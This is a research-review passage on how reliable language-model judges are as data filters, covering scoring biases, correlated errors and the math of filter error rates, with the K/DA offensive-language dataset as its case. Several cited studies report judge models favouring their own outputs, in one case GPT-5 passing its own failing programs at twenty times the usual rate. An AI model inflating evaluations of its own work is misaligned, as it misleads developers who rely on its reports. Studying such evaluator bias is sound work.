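In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the human ratings, averaged over the four criteria.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with a human-written summary | 0.165 |
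| BERTScore | 0.225 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 |
| GPTScore, based on how probable GPT-3.5 finds the summary | 0.417 |
| UniEval, a smaller neural network for evaluating text | 0.474 |
| GPT-4 with a bare request for a score | 0.479 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, without the generated steps | 0.500 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, without the probabilities | 0.502 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 |

Most of G-Eval's success came from GPT-4 rather than from the method. A bare request to GPT-4 did slightly better than UniEval, and the rest of the method added only 0.035 to the correlation, whereas replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 added 0.113. The probabilities helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. On Kendall's tau, another rank measure, GPT-4 did worse with the probabilities (0.418) than without them (0.446). Liu and colleagues attribute this to how tau treats ties, which are much more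 common among whole-number scores.

A second test was closer to a meaning filter's job because it measured whether summaries contained claims that their articles didn't support. On summaries that mostly copied phrases from the article, the correlation with human judgments was 0.505 for BERTScore and 0.685 for G-Eval with GPT-4. On summaries that reworded the article more freely, BERTScore fell to 0.008 and G-Eval to 0.537. Pauli and colleagues later found the same weakness in similarity measures when they planted errors in rewrites.

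Newer models don't always match the original result. On SummEval, *SLMJury* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.293 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.324 for Qwen2.5-7B and roughly zero for the smallest Llama model. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from six small open judges whose scores were weighted by probability. The highest correlation was 0.469 when judges scored from 1 to 5 (Gemma 2 9B) and 0.566 when they scored from 1 to 10 (Gemma 3 12B). The second figure is higher than GPT-4's in 2023, but the comparison is rough because *JudgeMoE* seems to use one correlation across all four criteria instead of averaging four.

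They also combined the six judges. With equal weights, the combination reached 0.640 on the longer scale but only 0.442 on the shorter one, where the best single judge did better. Across their datasets, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.78. Because the judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding a second or third judge to a filter removes fewer of them than it would if their errors were independent.

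Success on SummEval may also be weak evidence of success on rewrites by current models, because SummEval's summaries are older than today's language models. *References Matter* (2025) found that measures based on human-written references generally correlated better with people's ratings on SummEval than on summaries written by large language models. It didn't test prompted judges, but K/DA's candidates were all written by such models. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of many ways of scoring text, reports that later studies often found that scores correlated inconsistently with human judgments, or not at all.

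The best judge also depends on the criterion. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that no single model was best at judging all three of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. It also found a correlation of 0.71 between how well models summarised and how well they judged summaries. If a similar correlation holds for rewriting, a small model that writes many bad candidates, as Trillion-7B seems to have done, is also likely to filter them poorly.

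### Bunching on a few scores

When a judge gives nearly every text a 3, the scores can't separate good texts from bad ones. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how often judges gave the same score to two chatbot answers when one was known to be better. The judges scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B's was the same in 35%. In those tied pairs, the weighted score picked the better answer about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

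A longer scale doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Wang and colleagues used a scale of 99 scores instead of nine, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20% and Llama's fell only to 24%, apparently because the models kept giving the same few scores. But when they calculated the weighted score and rounded it to a whole number, the longer scale cut ties to 3% for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama.

The weighted score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On the main dataset, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 88% and Llama's from 72% to 79% when the models scored answers one at a time without giving an explanation. The benefit was smaller when the models wrote an explanation before the score. Explaining first cut the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from about 10% of the scale's length to 4%, probably because the model had already reached a conclusion in its explanation.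 Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt for each type of judgment, and their models date from 2024, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

Bunching can affect any judge that scores one pair at a time. An accept-or-reject filter bunches when it gives nearly every candidate the same verdict. If the developer can see the probability of "accept", they can rank the candidates by it and choose a stricter or looser cut-off. This only helps if the probabilities are informative, and Zhang and colleagues found that they often weren't on difficult hate speech. If a judge scores everything too high, weighting can't correct it, and the developer needs human labels to set the cut-off.

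### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two texts may favour the first or the second because of its position. Zheng and colleagues reported this in 2023 when they tested models as judges of chatbot answers, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues described it as unfairness the same year. The standard remedy is to run the comparison twice, with the texts in opposite orders. If the judge chooses by position alone, its two verdicts contradict each other and the result is counted as a tie.

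Wang, Zhang and Choi showed that such contradictions still contain useful information. Suppose a judge prefers text A with 90% probability when A comes first, and text B with 60% probability when B comes first. The verdicts conflict, but A's average probability is (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%, so the judge leans towards A. With Llama 3.1 8B, combining the two verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, while combining the probabilities before choosing a winner gave 73.1%.

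Position bias arises only when a judge is given competing texts. K/DA's tone filter receives one source and one candidate and doesn't choose between them, so it can't favour a candidate for its position. The meaning filter classifies five candidates in one prompt, so it could treat the first differently from the last. Jeon and colleagues don't report testing for this. A developer could do so by shuffling the same five candidates and counting how many verdicts change.

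Order may also have affected GPT-4 Turbo's ranking of the five versions of each sentence. Versions written with zero or three forum comments ranked first most often, but Jeon and colleagues don't mention shuffling the versions. If the prompt always listed them by number of comments, a preference for early items would have produced the same pattern. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking GPT-4o directly for a ranked list was the most accurate of the three list-based methods they tried, but also the most affected by order.

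### Order of the scale

Even a judge that sees a single text can favour a score because of its position in the list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models by describing the scores from 1 to 5 in ten different orders. Every score appeared in every position twice, so an unbiased judge should have picked each position about 20% of the time.

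On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite tendency, picking the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. A developer therefore can't assume that judges favour the top of a list, or fix the bias by choosing one order.

Xu and colleagues averaged the ten scores for each text and compared the result with ten scores from a fixed prompt. Varying the order raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human ratings on SummEval by 0.083, but GPT-OSS-120B's by only 0.018. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. For the models that benefited, three orders provided about two-thirds of the improvement and five provided about 85%. The method takes little compute, but it helps little when the judge wasn't already strongly biased.

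Offering only two choices doesn't remove this bias. In five of the six models, the bias was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. K/DA's Context Shift prompt names "context maintained" before "context shifted", so a judge that favours the first option would keep too many candidates, and one that favours the last would discard too many. Running the prompt again with the classes reversed would reveal either problem. The developer could then keep only the candidates that pass both times, or have a person check those whose verdict changes.

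Changing the order of the scale can have a large effect even when average correlations barely change. When Xu and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of several answers to the same prompt, a different order changed the winner for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset.

### Length and wording of the scale

The range of the scale matters too, but no range is best for every purpose. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the same 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models' average scores agreed best with people's on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale.

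Liu, James and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They tried five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each worked best for at least one combination of model and dataset. On SummEval, the best judge on the 1–10 scale beat the best one on the 1–5 scale. However, they measured only the correlation between model and human scores, while Li and colleagues measured whether the scores were the same. Matching scores matter more to a developer who plans to use a fixed cut-off.

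Using human labels to choose the score range helped little. Liu, James and colleagues tested this on 24 combinations of model and dataset, using labelled examples to choose both the range and the way of reading the score. The average correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.149 for probability-weighted scores on a fixed 1–5 scale and 0.181 on a fixed 1–10 scale. The best choices in hindsight would have reached 0.257, so the labelled examples often led to the wrong range.

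The type of judgment also affects how much the scale matters. Li and colleagues found that each model's scores were consistent across scales on ToxiGen but much less consistent on SummEval. This is mildly reassuring about K/DA's offensiveness scores, although a judge can make the same mistake on every scale.

The wording of the prompt can do more harm. Liu, James and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one phrased as a scoring rubric and one that told the judge to be critical, using two models, three datasets and two scales. The rubric wording did worse than the plain wording in all 12 combinations and lowered the average correlation from 0.323 to 0.228. The critical wording averaged 0.297 but did better than the plain wording in four combinations.

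Combining these wordings didn't help either. A pool of two models had an average correlation of 0.405 with human ratings, which fell to 0.388 when the researchers added the same models with the other two wordings. The judges' errors also became more similar. Subasic and colleagues did benefit from combining prompts, but their prompts all had the same meaning.

### Length of the text

Zheng and colleagues also reported in 2023 that judges tend to favour longer answers. This may be because longer answers usually contain more information, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Length bias doesn't seem to explain order bias. According to Xu and colleagues, later research found that the effect of order depends on the difference in quality between two answers, but not on their difference in length.

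This length bias could affect a filter that sees one pair at a time, because even a single text has a length. The bias might be hard to notice in K/DA's case. An offensive rewrite often needs extra words for the insult, so a tone filter that partly relied on length would often be right. It would misjudge short insults, such as a slang name in place of a neutral one, and long but harmless paraphrases.

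The early evidence came from chatbot answers, which can be many sentences long. K/DA's candidates are usually a single sentence, so the effect of length may well be smaller. A developer can test for it by padding harmless candidates with extra words. For example, "Are you by any chance any good at Rummikub these days?" should get the same offensiveness score as the original question. If the padded versions score higher, the developer can compare candidates only with others of similar length, or include short insults and long harmless sentences as examples in the prompt.

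### Irrelevant cues

Judges can also react to features unrelated to the criterion, as GPT-4 Turbo apparently did with dialect in Malik and colleagues' test. The model judged one sentence at a time, so the problem can arise without comparisons. However, Jeong and colleagues argue in *The Comparative Trap* (2025) that comparisons amplify a judge's biased preferences.

Polished writing can also distort the score. Li and colleagues cite evidence that judges put fluent style ahead of factual accuracy, which would lead a meaning filter to accept a well-written candidate with one wrong detail. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored model-written summaries higher than human-written ones even when people preferred the latter, and warned that judges might favour text from models.

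The prompt can mislead the judge. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test for this in which researchers give the judge a reference answer labelled with a score, change that score, and check whether the judge then scores other answers differently.

The worked examples in K/DA's filter prompts could have a similar effect. In the tone filter's prompt, the two labelled rewrites of the Rummikub question are almost identical except for "total troll" and "Rummikub master". This is good design because the judge has little else to base its label on. The Context Shift prompt is less carefully designed, since its example of a shifted context contains open obscenity while its example of a maintained context contains only insinuation. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore have labelled obscene candidates as "shifted" even if they kept the source's meaning.

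The Context Shift filter may therefore have lowered average offensiveness by discarding faithful but rude rewrites as well as rude replies. A developer could test this by replacing the obscene example with a polite reply, rerunning the filter on the same candidates and checking whether it accepts more faithful but rude rewrites.

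## Does a model judge its own output too kindly?

The biases described so far can affect a judge no matter who wrote the text. Two more problems can arise when a model filters its own sentences. The first is self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants. The second is a shared blind spot, a gap in knowledge or skill that leads the model to make a mistake when it writes and miss the same mistake when it filters.

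Suppose a model wrongly believes that a harmless nickname is an insult. It adds the nickname to make a sentence offensive, and as a filter it then accepts the sentence as offensive. The model isn't favouring its own work, because it would accept the same sentence from any other writer. An impartial judge can correct self-preference, but it can't correct this mistake unless it knows what the nickname means.

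### What self-preference would do to a filter

Most studies of self-preference have a model compare its own text with another model's. In K/DA, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every candidate, so the filters never make that comparison. If a filter raises the scores of all its own candidates by the same small amount, their order stays the same but more of them pass the cut-off.

Imagine 1,000 candidates, of which 400 are good. An unbiased filter accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so it keeps 440 candidates, and 27% of those are bad. A filter biased towards its own output might accept 90% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones, so it keeps 570, and 37% of those are bad. The developer sees only a retention rate of 57%, which could also come from an unbiased filter and better candidates. To tell the difference, the developer would have to mix in candidates from other writers and check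 whether the filter accepts bad ones less often when they aren't its own.

### Separating bias from quality

The early evidence didn't isolate self-preference. In Liu and colleagues' test of G-Eval, GPT-4 may have given model-written summaries high scores because it favours machine-written text in general. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, compared the scores models gave their own news summaries with those they gave other models' summaries, and found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But a model that writes better summaries than other models should score its own higher, so the higher scores could be deserved.

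Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore added an outside standard. They had a judge choose between its own answer and another model's, and had three other models vote on the same pairs. Their DBG score is the difference between the two win rates:

DBG = (judge's win rate for its own answers) − (outside models' win rate for those answers)

In one of their cases, Qwen2.5-72B had, if anything, underrated its own answers. It preferred them to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while the outside models preferred them 54.5% of the time. Without the outside models' votes, Qwen would have appeared to favour itself slightly, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

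The outside vote is a rough standard. On 100 pairs, it matched human choices 74% of the time (Cohen's kappa of about 0.43).

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. The same nine models then scored the answers one at a time, which is closer to a filter's job than choosing between two. In simplified form, the regression is:

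judge's score = a + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. The term a accounts for the judge's general leniency, so γ measures only the extra points the judge gives its own answers. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and a is zero, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.4 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

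GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers extra points, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. Some of the extra points may be deserved. The human ratings were noisy (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28), and if they miss part of what makes an answer good, the regression counts that part as bias.

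### How much survives a control?

A model that judges poorly can also get a high DBG score without favouring its own answers. Chen and colleagues found scores of 41.7% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 2.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and concluded that larger models are less biased. But a model that can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random will choose its own half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score will be 42%.

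Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took only cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competing one and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they repeated the measurement with the judge's answer replaced by another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. Their results for Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval, one of the datasets Chen and colleagues used, reverse the earlier trend.

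| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model was indeed guessing. The larger ones made fewer mistakes overall, but more of their remaining mistakes favoured themselves.

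Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. The share was higher on open-ended tasks than in mathematics, where it was almost zero. When Roytburg and colleagues reran Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 47% to 49% of the time and for other models' worse summaries 67% to 70% of the time. These figures give no sign that GPT-4 favoured itself, though they come from only 163 summaries and GPT-5 decided which ones were worse.

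The control accounts for most of the apparent favouritism, but this result is much less reassuring about filters. The votes that the control subtracts are still votes for bad answers, and a bad candidate does the same damage to the dataset whether the filter accepted it out of favouritism or because it failed to detect the fault. The control mainly shows that changing the writer often wouldn't help, since these judges were nearly as likely to accept another writer's bad answer to the same question.

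### Yes-or-no verdicts

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes the test most like a filter. Twelve models judged whether a text met a single criterion, yes or no. Software could determine the correct answer in two of the three datasets, one with instructions such as "no commas" and one with programming problems and tests the code had to pass. Pombal and colleagues divided a judge's false acceptance rate for its own output by its rate for unrelated models' output, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

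On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were not statistically distinguishable from 1. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. At a ratio of 20, if GPT-5 wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures, it would wrongly pass 20% of its own. Despite this high ratio, GPT-5 made few errors overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

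A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard all 12 judges found them, GPT-5's ratio still ranged from 7 to 15 in three of the four groups, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell to about 1 in the hardest group. But GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when it writes a program and when it judges it. This check can't rule that out, because the other judges wouldn't find that program especially hard. The ratio therefore combines favoritism with these repeated misreadings, which makes it the right measure for a developer who wants to know how many extra bad candidates a self-filter lets through.

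The third dataset, of medical conversations, included more subjective criteria. There the ratio was 1.5 for GPT-5 but 0.7 and 0.8 for the two Llama judges, which were stricter with their own output. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, which suggests that a tone filter may be more vulnerable to it than a meaning filter. However, these ratios depend on a majority vote of five models rather than on people or software.

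On the simple instructions, judges favoured their own output much less when they gave yes-or-no verdicts than when they compared two texts directly. Studies based on direct comparisons therefore probably overstate the bias of an accept-or-reject filter.

### Ranks, scores and labels

Newer models still favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers came last overall, ranked their own answers higher than the other models did.

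The same judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the scores showed a different pattern from the rankings. The gap between a judge's score for its own answer and the other judges' scores for it ranged from −0.75 to +0.67. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest gap, −0.75, even though it ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did. It may have scored every model's answers strictly. A filter with a fixed cut-off uses scores rather than ranks, so Terra might discard too many of its own candidates even though it prefers them to other models'.

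Ansari and colleagues haven't finished collecting doctors' reviews, so it isn't yet known whether the judges or their rivals were more accurate. A model may rank its own answers highly because it judges them by the same standard it used to write them. It may also favor familiar wording. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in the same attractive style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%.

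In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference using ready-made sentences, so the models' own wording could not affect the scores. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. All ten then scored the sets from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores, but the effect shrank to 0.003 points once the analysis accounted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

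The researchers then told the judges who had made each set, sometimes falsely. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled as another language model's, and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. In a follow-up with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the score for feasibility.

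Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite. When they showed the judges which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. One possible reason for the difference is that "your own" is unambiguous, while a model may not connect a product name with itself. The medical answers were also long, which may have reduced the label's influence.

It is safest for a developer to run the filter in a new conversation and not mention who wrote the candidates. If the model filters in the same conversation where it wrote the candidates, the conversation shows that they are its own, which may act like a label. K/DA's candidates are short and full of slang from forum comments, so they probably contain less of GPT-4 Turbo's style than a long medical answer would.

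### Different models, same mistakes

Replacing the filter with another model removes self-preference in the strict sense, but the new model may have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges checking factual answers marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. This inflated the results of weaker models, particularly those from the judge's own company or family.

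Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information several judges provide when their errors overlap. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges.

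Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, chose the better of two chatbot answers 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a dataset about the safety of answers, the closest of these tests to judging offensiveness, their accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The average correlation was about the same between strong models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Between a strong model and a small open one, it was only 0.07.

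These correlations matter a great deal to a developer who wants to add a second filter and keep only the candidates that both accept. If each filter wrongly accepts a share p of the bad candidates, both will accept this share:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The table assumes that each filter accepts 20% of bad candidates and rejects 20% of good ones, and that the same correlation applies to both kinds of error.

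| Filters | Bad candidates accepted | Good candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 20% | 20% |
| Two, error correlation 0.56 | 13% | 27% |
| Two, error correlation 0.07 | 5% | 35% |

The less similar filter catches many more bad candidates, but the pair also discards more good ones. That trade is reasonable when new candidates are easy to generate, unless the second filter can't interpret recent slang and rejects nearly every candidate that contains it. A small open model is also likely to make more than 20% of these mistakes, which would weaken the advantage.

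Combining strong and weak judges produced mixed results. On the safety dataset, a majority vote of six strong and five small models was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On the general dataset, the three strong models did better, at 93.3% against 91.5%. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote of five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

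A different kind of judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that both made many of the same errors. Agreement among judges can also be misleading. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the judges' ratings of a model's behavior matched the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same samples didn't.

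### The case for self-filtering

The best argument for letting a model filter its own work is that recognising a good example can be easier than writing one. Jeon and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was weak at writing implicitly offensive sentences directly, but very effective at picking them out when given definitions and examples.

There are good reasons to believe them. When a model writes a candidate, it has to preserve the meaning, find an insult and avoid open swearing together, while each of K/DA's filters checks a finished sentence for one quality. Developers also train models to avoid being offensive, which may make insults harder to write without making them harder to recognise. Many of K/DA's bad candidates come from irrelevant forum comments rather than from the model's blind spots, and a model that worked such a comment into a sentence may easily detect the mismatch afterwards.

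Even an imperfect self-filter makes the data better than the raw candidates, as long as it accepts good candidates at a higher rate than bad ones. If the model overrates all its own output by the same amount, a stricter cut-off can compensate.

But Jeon and colleagues didn't test the claim by measuring writing and recognition against the same outside standard. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, did so for tasks with known answers. They had 37 models solve problems in nine datasets and judge one another's solutions as correct or incorrect. Their measure of a filter's usefulness is:

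gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

If half of a model's answers are correct, but 70% of the answers a checking model accepts are correct, the gain in accuracy is 20 percentage points. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger for answers from related models, and largest for answers from other model families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

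This seems to conflict with Hossain and colleagues' finding that judges from different companies share as many errors as judges from the same one. But Lu and colleagues tested mostly open models of up to 72 billion parameters, while Hossain and colleagues compared companies using only six of the strongest models. Family may be a useful guide only when it reflects a difference in how the models answer. A developer can check this by having both models judge a few hundred human-labelled candidates and counting the errors they share.

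Self-checking helped Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 somewhat, but Qwen3 and the DeepSeek reasoning models gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest that these newer models already check their work as they write, since 96% of Qwen3's solutions contained phrases such as "let me check", compared with 1% to 2% for the older families. K/DA's meaning filter used GPT-4 Turbo, which is closer to the older group, and had it output a label without reasoning first. K/DA may therefore have benefited more from self-filtering than a project with a current reasoning model would.

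The type of task also mattered. Models gained most in mathematics, logic and Sudoku, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. They gained less on knowledge questions, because checking an answer requires the same facts as producing it. Lu and colleagues note that Song and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast between Sudoku and factual recall.

This distinction probably separates K/DA's two filters. A model needs little beyond the two sentences to notice that a candidate answers its source instead of restating it, but it can't notice that an ordinary-looking word has become an insult unless it knows the word. The filter has less to go on here than the writer, because it doesn't see the forum comments. K/DA's claim that recognition is easier is therefore most plausible for mockery and familiar slang, and least plausible for the new slang that K/DA was mainly meant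 to capture.

### Which of K/DA's results escape the circle?

GPT-4 Turbo generated, filtered and scored the pairs in K/DA, so its scores can't show whether it overlooked the same faults each time. But it didn't always agree with its earlier judgments. In the English run, it gave low consistency scores to pairs it had accepted as having the same meaning.

Self-preference is unlikely to have distorted the comparison between filter prompts much. Every prompt filtered candidates generated by GPT-4 Turbo, so any constant bonus would have raised all the scores equally. Blind spots could still have distorted the comparison, because a prompt that kept more insults unfamiliar to GPT-4 Turbo would not have scored higher for keeping them.

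The comparison with other datasets is more vulnerable to self-preference, because people or other models wrote those texts. Even a slight self-preference could explain K/DA's small lead over KODOLI in implicit offensiveness, but not its much larger lead in consistency over the other paired datasets.

The runs with Trillion-7B and Gemma2-9B changed the writer and the filter but kept GPT-4 Turbo as the scorer. GPT-4 Turbo gave its own pairs a higher consistency score, which could therefore partly reflect bias towards its own output, but it scored Trillion-7B's pairs slightly higher than its own for implicit offensiveness.

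Some results don't depend on GPT-4 Turbo's scores, including the Korean raters' ratings of the finished pairs. The raters also judged the output of detoxification models in three comparisons of 15 sentences each. They preferred the model trained on K/DA to the same model without this training and to versions trained on two other datasets. However, they were told to pick the output that reduced offensiveness more effectively, so a model could have won by deleting part of the message.

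Jeon and colleagues also measured the toxicity of the models' output with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. Lower scores are better. KOLD is another Korean dataset of offensive language.

| Source of test sentences | Original sentences | Rewritten by the untrained model | Rewritten after training on K/DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| K/DA | 2.339 | 1.726 | 1.301 |
| KOLD | 2.180 | 1.792 | 1.711 |
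| BEEP | 1.944 | 1.626 | 1.640 |

Training on K/DA clearly helped with K/DA's own test sentences. On KOLD the improvement was about the size of the standard error, and on BEEP there was none. GPT-4 Turbo wrote and filtered K/DA's test sentences as well as its training data, so the one clear improvement is only partly independent of the model's own judgment.

Nearly all of these outside checks examined only text the filters kept. Only the raters' forced choices included rejected candidates, and those choices can't show how many good candidates GPT-4 Turbo rejected.

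## What do filter errors do to the data and to models trained on it?

Few projects publish their filters' error rates. A developer who can estimate those rates and the quality of the unfiltered candidates can work out how much bad data ends up in the finished dataset.

### From error rates to bad pairs

Let g be the share of candidates that are good, a the share of good candidates that the filter accepts, and f the share of bad candidates that it accepts. The share of good items in the finished dataset is then:

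g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × f)

Suppose a filter accepts 86% of good candidates and 14% of bad ones. From a hypothetical batch of 400 good and 600 bad candidates, it keeps 344 good ones and 84 bad ones. The filter judges 86% of the batch correctly, but almost 20% of the 428 candidates in the final dataset are bad. It also discards 56 good candidates.

With the same filter, a weaker writer produces a much worse dataset.

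| Good candidates before filtering | Kept | Bad ones among them | Bad share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 212 | 126 | 59% |
| 40% | 428 | 84 | 20% |
| 70% | 644 | 42 | 7% |

The filter multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by a/f, here about 6. Halving the false acceptance rate to 7% would double that factor, while accepting every good candidate would raise it by only 16%. A developer who wants cleaner data should therefore reduce false acceptances first.

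A second filter that checks for the same faults multiplies the ratio again, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first filter's. The table assumes that both filters have the same error rates and that the dataset contains only candidates both accept.

| Errors of the second filter | Good kept | Bad kept | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second filter | 344 | 84 | 20% |
| Independent of the first | 296 | 12 | 4% |
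| Correlation of 0.5 with the first | 320 | 48 | 13% |
| Identical to the first | 344 | 84 | 20% |

K/DA's two filters check for different faults, so they don't give this protection. A faithful but harmless candidate should pass the meaning filter, which leaves only the tone filter to catch it. Suppose 300 of the 600 bad candidates fail only on meaning, 200 only on tone and 100 on both. Two filters with the same rates as before and independent errors would keep 296 good candidates and 62 bad ones, so 17% of the dataset would still be bad.

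### Estimating the true share from a small sample

The filter in the example accepts 42.8% of the candidates, close to the true share of good ones, 40%, only because the 84 false acceptances and 56 false rejections happen to mostly cancel out. If only 10% of the candidates were good, the filter would accept 21.2%, and if 90% were good, it would accept 78.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern, in which an imperfect judge overstates low shares and understates high ones.

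They correct it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. The retention rate, r, is the sum of correct and false acceptances:

r = a × g + f × (1 − g)

Solving for g gives the true share of good candidates:

g = (r − f) / (a − f)

With the numbers above, g = (0.428 − 0.14) / (0.86 − 0.14) = 0.40.

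In practice, the developer has to estimate a and f from human labels. Suppose someone who knows the slang labels a random 200 of the 1,000 candidates, marking 78 as good and 122 as bad. The filter had accepted 67 of the good ones (85.9%) and 15 of the bad ones (12.3%). The formula then gives 41.4%, which is close to the true value.

The reader's own count, 78 out of 200, already gives an estimate of 39%. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the human count and about 8 for the corrected figure, so the correction doesn't improve the estimate for this batch. It becomes useful with the next batch, where the developer can reuse the old error rates without labeling more data. If the filter accepts 30% of that batch, the estimated share of good candidates is (0.30 − 0.123) / (0.859 − 0.123), or 24%.

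This works only if the filter has the same error rates in both batches. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses this assumption for judges that score several models' output. The assumption would fail for offensive language whenever the forums adopt new slang that the filter doesn't recognize.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. However, the corrected share in that example is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval, so most developers would need more labels for the same precision. They can reduce the number needed by labelling about ten good and ten bad items first, then collecting more of whichever type adds more uncertainty.

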